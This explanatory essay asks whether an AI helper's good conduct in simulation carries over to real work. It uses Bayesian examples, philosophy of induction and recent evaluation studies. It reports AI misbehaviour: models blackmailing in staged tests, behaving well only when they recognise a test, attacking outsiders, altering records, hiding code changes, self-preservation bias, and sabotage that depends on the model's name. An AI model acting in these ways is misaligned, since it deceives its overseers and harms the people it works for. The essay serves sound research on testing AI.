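These results justify forecasts of fairly common behaviour in familiar uses. A developer with an older model in service can often predict, to within a factor of two, how frequently its successor will show a known fault. But forecasts are occasionally wrong by a factor of 21, so a release decision should not rest on a single forecast.

Simulations usually miss rare acts. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI states that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it in addition to deliberate attempts to provoke failures.

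Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. This could help a great deal, provided developers know which conversations are risky.

Common faults might still be a guide to rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge look for any misalignment in how models from four companies replied to ordinary WildChat messages. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, the tool for staged audits of serious misbehaviour, and their ranking on WildChat was almost identical to their ranking on Petri. One explanation is that a model's everyday conduct reflects something more general, which would support the hope that alignment transfers. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday faults too. They don't know which explanation is right.

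Results for GPT-6 Astra give some reason for caution about predicting deployment behaviour from simulation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking scenarios, Astra tried to attack outsiders far more often than Sol did, although it usually recognised the scenarios as fake, which weakens the comparison. Both findings could be correct, because ordinary programming rarely presents an agent with a failed hacking exercise and the opportunity to attack a stranger's project.

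Replaying old conversations can't show how a new model will use powers the old model lacked, because the conversations contain only what people asked of the old model. If a firm lets its new assistant approve payments by itself, developers can't find out what it will do with that authority by replaying last month's email, however many times they try.

Before a first deployment, developers have no earlier deployment conversations on which to base forecasts. The helper trained in game worlds has no predecessor at the accounting firm, and its conversations in the games did not cover tax. Its developers could use another assistant's conversations, but the forecasts would have larger errors. They could also start the helper on work where its mistakes would do little harm and collect conversations from that. Those conversations would support forecasts about low-stakes work, but the developers would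 again lack relevant conversations when they gave the helper access to the bank account.

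## What would count as evidence of transfer

Developers who are about to give the helper access to the bank account have no record of how it behaves with one. They have to rely on other evidence, and much of what seems to show transfer would look the same without it. An observation $E$ supports transfer, $T$, only if it is more likely when alignment transfers than when it doesn't:

$$\frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)} > 1.$$

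The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright uses a similar standard for medical research. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011), she writes that a finding is evidence for a hypothesis roughly when it is surprising in itself but not surprising given the hypothesis. By this standard, the helper's thousandth well-behaved game is very weak evidence, because everybody expected it.

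### Fifty passes

Suppose the developers consider three hypotheses about the helper:

- It serves its principal everywhere (probability 0.5).
- It follows a proxy goal that makes it fail one test in ten (0.4).
- It behaves well only in tests (0.1).

The helper then passes 50 tests. The first and third hypotheses both predict this with certainty, while the second gives it a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the helper serves its principal everywhere is now

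$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.9^{50} + 0.1} \approx 0.83.$$

The tests have cut the probability of the proxy goal to 0.3%, but the probability of the third hypothesis has risen from 10% to about 17%. Further passes can't help much. Even if they ruled out the proxy goal entirely, the probability of the first hypothesis would only reach $0.5/0.6$, or about 0.833, because passes leave it five times as likely as the third, as it was before testing. The $3/n$ rule has the same limitation, since it covers only faults that can show up in the tests.

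### Green emeralds and grue ones

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem, which he called the new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if somebody observes it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the first one dug up after that date will be blue.

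Goodman argued that "grue" seems like an artificial word with a date hidden in it only because we start with "green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define "green". His solution was to prefer words that people have long used to make successful predictions, such as "green".

"Obeys" and "obeys in simulation" also fit the helper's record equally well. People find the first more natural, but the helper's behaviour depends on which rule its network learned, and that needn't be the one people find natural. The helper's case is worse than the emerald's in one respect, because nothing inside an emerald could respond to the date, whereas the helper's network receives clues that it has left simulation and may have learned to respond to them.

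*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks that perform almost equally well on familiar data can behave differently on new data. The researchers trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could get every training string right by checking either that the string had as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The training data left out strings such as ")(", on which the two rules disagree. All the networks got at least 99% of strings like those in training right. On the new strings, some networks counted brackets, others checked the nesting, and a few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket.

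This last group can't have used its odd rule on familiar strings, because that rule gets only about 75% of them right. These networks followed one rule on familiar data and another elsewhere, without anything resembling an intention to deceive. The team suspects that the odd rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only where it lowered their accuracy. A helper that behaves well only in tests could arise the same way.

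Earlier training can also determine which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples, as it did for the dispatchers that read about the Charter. Anthropic trained models on documents that set out different values, then gave them all the same examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then applied the values from its own documents to unrelated subjects, such as art and transport.

### The extrapolator's circle

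The developers could choose between "obeys" and "obeys in simulation" by showing that the firm resembles the games in the ways that matter. But to know which ways matter, they would need to know how the helper behaves at the firm, and then they wouldn't need the games. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. His book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is mostly about biology and social science, where researchers study rats or pilot schemes because they can't experiment on the people they want to learn about.

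Steel's solution is to compare the steps of a process instead of its final result. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically feed them to people to find out which animal humans resemble, so they compared how each species breaks the poisons down. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. Human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, without having traced the whole process in humans.

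The method works only if researchers know where an important difference is likely to arise. For the helper, the steps might be identifying the principal, working out what they want, judging whether the situation is real, and acting. The developers can compare the first two safely by giving the helper copies of the firm's old mail and no power to act on it. The third step is like the second stage of metabolism, because a difference there could reverse the outcome. Copied mail is least suited to testing this step, because the helper may notice that the mail is old. Trott raises a similar doubt about the aflatoxin research, which compared human cells in a dish with cells in living animals.

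Steel's method avoids the circularity for some steps, but the developers still have to guess about others. Trott concludes that many, perhaps most, extrapolations in biology and social science are premature.

### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

Cartwright thinks people ask the wrong question when they ask whether a result has "external validity", meaning whether it holds outside the study. In *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’*, she argues that the size of an effect almost never carries over unchanged. It does so reliably only if both places have the same causal laws and the same mix of relevant circumstances. The earlier formula for the firm's failure rate allowed for a different mix of situations, but it assumed that in any given situation the helper would fail as often at the firm as in a game. Someone who doubts transfer would dispute that assumption.

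She argues that a tendency can carry over. A tendency is a stable contribution that a cause makes even when other causes outweigh it. Trials in Tennessee showed that smaller classes improved children's reading. California then cut class sizes almost in half and saw little improvement. The usual explanation is that California suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, so the quality of both fell. Small classes may have helped there too, just as gravity still pulls on a pin while a magnet lifts it.

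When asking whether a training method transfers, it helps to think of its effect as a tendency. A method might reliably push agents towards serving their principals, while pressure to finish a task pushes them the other way. The pressure to finish may have been stronger in Mythos 5, which recognised that its attack would harm a real person but continued. The developers would need to know how strong the method's push is and what opposing pressures the agents will face at the firm.

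A believer in transfer could explain away any failure by pointing to an opposing cause. Cartwright answers that establishing a tendency requires a theory that lets researchers calculate each cause's contribution separately, as physicists can with magnets and gravity. A handful of trials isn't enough. Byrnes wanted a theory behind simbox tests for a similar reason.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer a small piece of such a theory. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. They gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that

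$$P(\text{agent chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the others, although training hadn't rewarded the agents for consistent preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features the second stage didn't reward. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the new feature much less.

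Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It predicted them well, including for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. The agents and mazes were tiny, but the study suggests that developers may be able to predict which proxies a training method will produce. If early preferences persist in larger agents too, Ngo was right to want instructions early in training.

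### Tests that separate the hypotheses

Without a theory, developers can still choose tests on which the three hypotheses disagree. Suppose that a helper with a proxy goal passes 90% of ordinary tests but only half of those set in a new family of simulators. Suppose also that a helper that behaves well only in tests passes half of the tests that it mistakes for real work. Starting from the original probabilities, ten passes on each kind of test would give:

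| Ten passes on | Serves its principal | Follows a proxy | Behaves only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 68% | 19% | 14% |
| Tests in new simulators | 83% | under 1% | 17% |
| Tests it mistakes for real work | 78% | 22% | under 1% |

Ten passes on each of the last two kinds of test would raise the probability of the first hypothesis above 99%, far higher than a million ordinary passes could. This assumes that the new simulators really are new and that the helper really is fooled.

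### Simulators left out of training

The developers could build the helper's training games in eight engines and test it in a ninth. If it passes, that is evidence that it didn't learn a proxy that relies on some feature found only in the first eight. Passing does little to rule out that the helper behaves well only in tests, because the ninth engine is also a simulation.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show how much the distance between training and testing matters. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on staged temptations similar to those in Anthropic's earlier tests, in which models blackmailed an executive. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

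A very different set of examples, in which the assistant gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit. The difference seems to have mattered in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the staged temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

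Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate was weak evidence of transfer, and the improvement from giving advice was much stronger evidence. But passing one family of unfamiliar tests doesn't rule out failures in another. After Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, its research blog described a broader search of simulated deployments that found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

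A simulator also stops being held out once developers use its results to choose between training methods. They would then need a tenth engine that nobody tests on until the end of development.

Looking only at the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar worlds may also mislead developers. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), a robot policy trained in three simulated scenes succeeded 88.7% of the time in those scenes and 61.3% in 50 unseen ones. Training in more scenes, up to 50, improved its performance in unseen scenes but worsened it in familiar ones. Both changes narrowed the gap, but only the first was an improvement. These results concern skill, but a helper could also close its gap by becoming equally careless everywhere.

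It may be better to search for the worlds where the helper does worst than to draw worlds at random. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the two approaches in training. Regret is the difference between an agent's score in a world and the best score it could have got there. Agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds learned proxy goals. Methods that look for worlds with high regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A tester could also look for games with high regret to expose a proxy goal.

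### Conduct as realism rises

If the helper behaves well only when it recognises a test, it should behave worse as the tests become more convincing. The earlier formula for its misbehaviour in tests, $F = d\,m_T + (1-d)\,m_R$, lets developers estimate what they can't observe. If two versions of a test have recognition rates $d_1$ and $d_2$ and misbehaviour rates $F_1$ and $F_2$, then

$$m_R - m_T = \frac{F_2 - F_1}{d_1 - d_2}.$$

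Suppose the helper recognises 90% of the cruder tests as tests and misbehaves in 0.5% of all the cruder tests. It recognises 60% of the more realistic ones and misbehaves in 2% of all of those. The difference between $m_R$ and $m_T$ is then $1.5/0.3$, or 5 percentage points. Putting this back into the formula gives $m_T = 0$ and $m_R = 5\%$, so the helper misbehaves in 5% of the jobs it believes to be real, although neither set of tests showed a rate above 2%.

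Unchanged behavior is good evidence against the third hypothesis if the model's recognition of tests falls from 90% to 60%, but hardly any evidence if it falls only from 99% to 97%. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognize, would misbehave in 0.05% of tests at 99% recognition and 0.15% at 97%. Few developers would notice that difference. Current attempts to increase realism can be closer to this second case, since GPT-5.5 still recognized about 90% of the most realistic coding audits.

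The estimate also assumes that only recognition has changed, but making audits more realistic has tended to change the temptations in them too. And it can't detect a helper that steals only when it is completely certain a job is real.

### Changing what the model believes

Testers can instead keep the situation the same and change whether the model believes it is real. If the model still behaves the same way, that counts against the third hypothesis, provided its belief changed.

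The wording of an instruction can make a large difference. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answers whenever it believed it was in a test. When they told the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation, the rate of section signs fell almost to zero on every set of prompts. Telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model in deployment. A tester who had tried only the second instruction might have concluded that the model's behavior barely depended on whether it believed it was being tested.

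A belief can also pass every check and still have little influence. Telling a model in its instructions that cheating is acceptable during training can stop the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection by using invented documents to implant a belief. The model behaved in checks as if it held the belief, but learning to cheat still made it misbehave more widely. The plain instruction still worked. Mythos 5 showed a similar split after the UK AI Security Institute corrected its summary.

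Researchers can also edit the network's internal activity to weaken or strengthen its signals of being in a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing the signal in either direction made Qwen3-30B-Thinking show a bias towards its own preservation less often. The rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% in one direction and to 27.0% in the other. This may be noise, since the results for this model varied a lot, or any disturbance may lower the rate. In either case, a researcher who had pushed in only one direction could have mistaken the drop for an effect of the model's belief about whether it was being tested.

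Doubts about the method put a new limit on what passes can show. Suppose the helper has passed ten tests in new simulators and ten that were supposed to seem real, but the developers think there is an even chance that it saw through all ten of the latter. A helper that behaves well only in tests would then have about a 50% chance of passing them all. The first hypothesis falls from above 99% to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.91,$$

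and more tests of the same kind can't raise it. The developers would gain more from checking whether the method works, or from using a second method that would fail for different reasons.

### Looking for the wish inside the network

Suppose researchers found a pattern in the helper's network that represented the principal's wish in the same way whether the principal was a blob in the simulation or an accountant in the real world. If altering the pattern made the helper pursue the altered wish in both worlds, that would be strong evidence that the helper had not just learned a proxy, such as following whoever wears a hat. A helper relying on that proxy would not need to represent the principal's wish.

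Parts of this experiment have been done. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave a language model a grid to cross and trained classifiers on its internal activity to find where it represented itself and its goal. But the model only moved around grids, and its goal was a location.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) seems to have the closest result on wishes across different settings. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity, to predict what a model prefers when it plays its usual assistant character. The probe also did better than a baseline at predicting the preferences of every other character the model played. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the preferences of an evil character, even though those preferences were slightly negatively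 correlated with the assistant's. This suggests that the network partly reuses one representation of what a character wants. The correlation is weak, though, and the preferences belong to characters the model plays, so the result doesn't show that the model represents a user's wishes in this way.

Finding a representation doesn't show that the model acts on it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines how a model chooses between its memory and the information in its prompt. Researchers could read a signal of a source's authority in questions about states and in questions about countries. But using the signal found in one subject to intervene in the other hardly changed the model's choices. The dispatcher had a similar gap between knowing the Charter and acting on it.

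The bracket experiment shows that, conversely, a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Networks whose attention focused on misplaced brackets in familiar strings usually checked the nesting of new strings too. But when Li and colleagues disabled the parts responsible for this focus, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. The pattern was a useful sign of which rule a network had learned, even where the network didn't use the pattern to apply that rule.

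The helper's developers could look for such signs by training a few hundred small helpers, seeing which ones go wrong in an unfamiliar world, and comparing their networks. They would then have to assume that the signs mean the same thing in a much larger helper at the firm, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

An internal measure might also give early warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a measure of how far a model has taken on a proxy reward, calculated only from coding tasks. Across checkpoints saved during training, it accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Both rose during training, so the correlation could be a coincidence. The paper's better evidence is that the coding measure began to rise about 45 training steps before the rate of misaligned answers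 did, although unrelated trends can also start at different times.

Evidence from inside a network would be especially valuable because it doesn't depend on the model misbehaving in front of testers. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for current methods. Finding nothing wrong inside the model would therefore be only weak evidence that its alignment transfers.

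### Forecasts before release

A forecast registered before release keeps developers from reinterpreting a bad result afterwards. OpenAI registered such forecasts for common faults in ChatGPT. To test transfer, though, the forecast should cover an outcome for which the hypotheses give different predictions.

Suppose the helper hid complaints in 1% of its tests. If its conduct transfers, it should hide about 10 complaints in its first 1,000 real jobs. If it misbehaves mainly when it believes a job is real, it should hide about 45, based on the 4.5% rate from the earlier example. Chance would rarely make one result look like the other, so the developers could learn which prediction is right within weeks.

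Checking the forecast requires an accurate count of hidden complaints, however. A helper that hides complaints well will also hide them from whoever is counting, so the firm might find only 10 of 45. The firm would have to phone a random sample of clients and ask whether they had complained. Even a correct forecast is evidence only about the powers the helper had at the time.

### Raising the stakes in steps

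The firm can extend the helper's powers gradually. The helper might first draft payments for a partner to approve, then make payments of up to \$100 by itself, then \$1,000, and so on. Its record at each stage is the only kind of evidence here that comes from real work, so it can count against both the possibility that the helper learned a proxy goal and the possibility that it behaves well only in tests.

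Each step rules out only some of the dangerous helpers. A clean year with \$1,000 payments counts against a helper that would steal \$1,000, but not against one like Ngo's hoarding executive, who would wait for \$50 million. If half of the third hypothesis's probability is on helpers that would wait for more than the firm ever risks in a trial, no number of clean steps will remove that half.

Success can also change the conditions that produced it. Steel gives the example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring poorer villagers, and stopped giving the feasts and bonuses that had kept those workers loyal. A study of the first harvests would have measured the early benefits correctly but predicted the later effects poorly.

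Similarly, after a clean year, the partners at the accounting firm may decide that nobody needs to check the helper's payments any more. The helper then enters the next stage with more money and less supervision than it had when it earned its good record. To keep the record relevant, the partners should change only one of these at a time.

### What would count against transfer

In the first calculation, a loyal helper, meaning one that serves its principal everywhere, never fails a test, so a single failure would reduce the probability that the helper is loyal to zero. That is too strict, since a loyal helper can make mistakes. Suppose instead that a loyal helper fails one test in 1,000 by accident, and that a helper that behaves well only in tests does the same. After 50 passes, the probability that the helper is loyal is still about 83%. This falls to 61% if the helper fails the 51st test,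 and to about 2% if it also fails the 52nd. A proxy goal is then by far the most likely explanation.

The kind of failure matters as much as the number of failures. A lapse in skill, such as misreading an email, is only weak evidence about the helper's alignment. But if the helper pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar simulator, that is strong evidence against transfer, even if its record in familiar ones is perfect.

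Changes in conduct also count against transfer if they depend on something that shouldn't matter to a loyal agent. In one test that Kutasov and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Some of the good behaviour it learned in safety training apparently depended on the name. For the same reason, developers should worry if the helper becomes less honest when a reliable experiment convinces it that a job is real, or if its misbehaviour rises steadily as tests become harder to recognise.

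These results would be evidence that one agent's alignment had not transferred. To count against the training method, the failures would have to recur in several agents trained with it from different random starting weights. In the bracket experiment, networks built and trained with the same settings sometimes learned different rules because they started from different weights or saw the examples in a different order. A single helper's good or bad behavior could likewise be due to chance.
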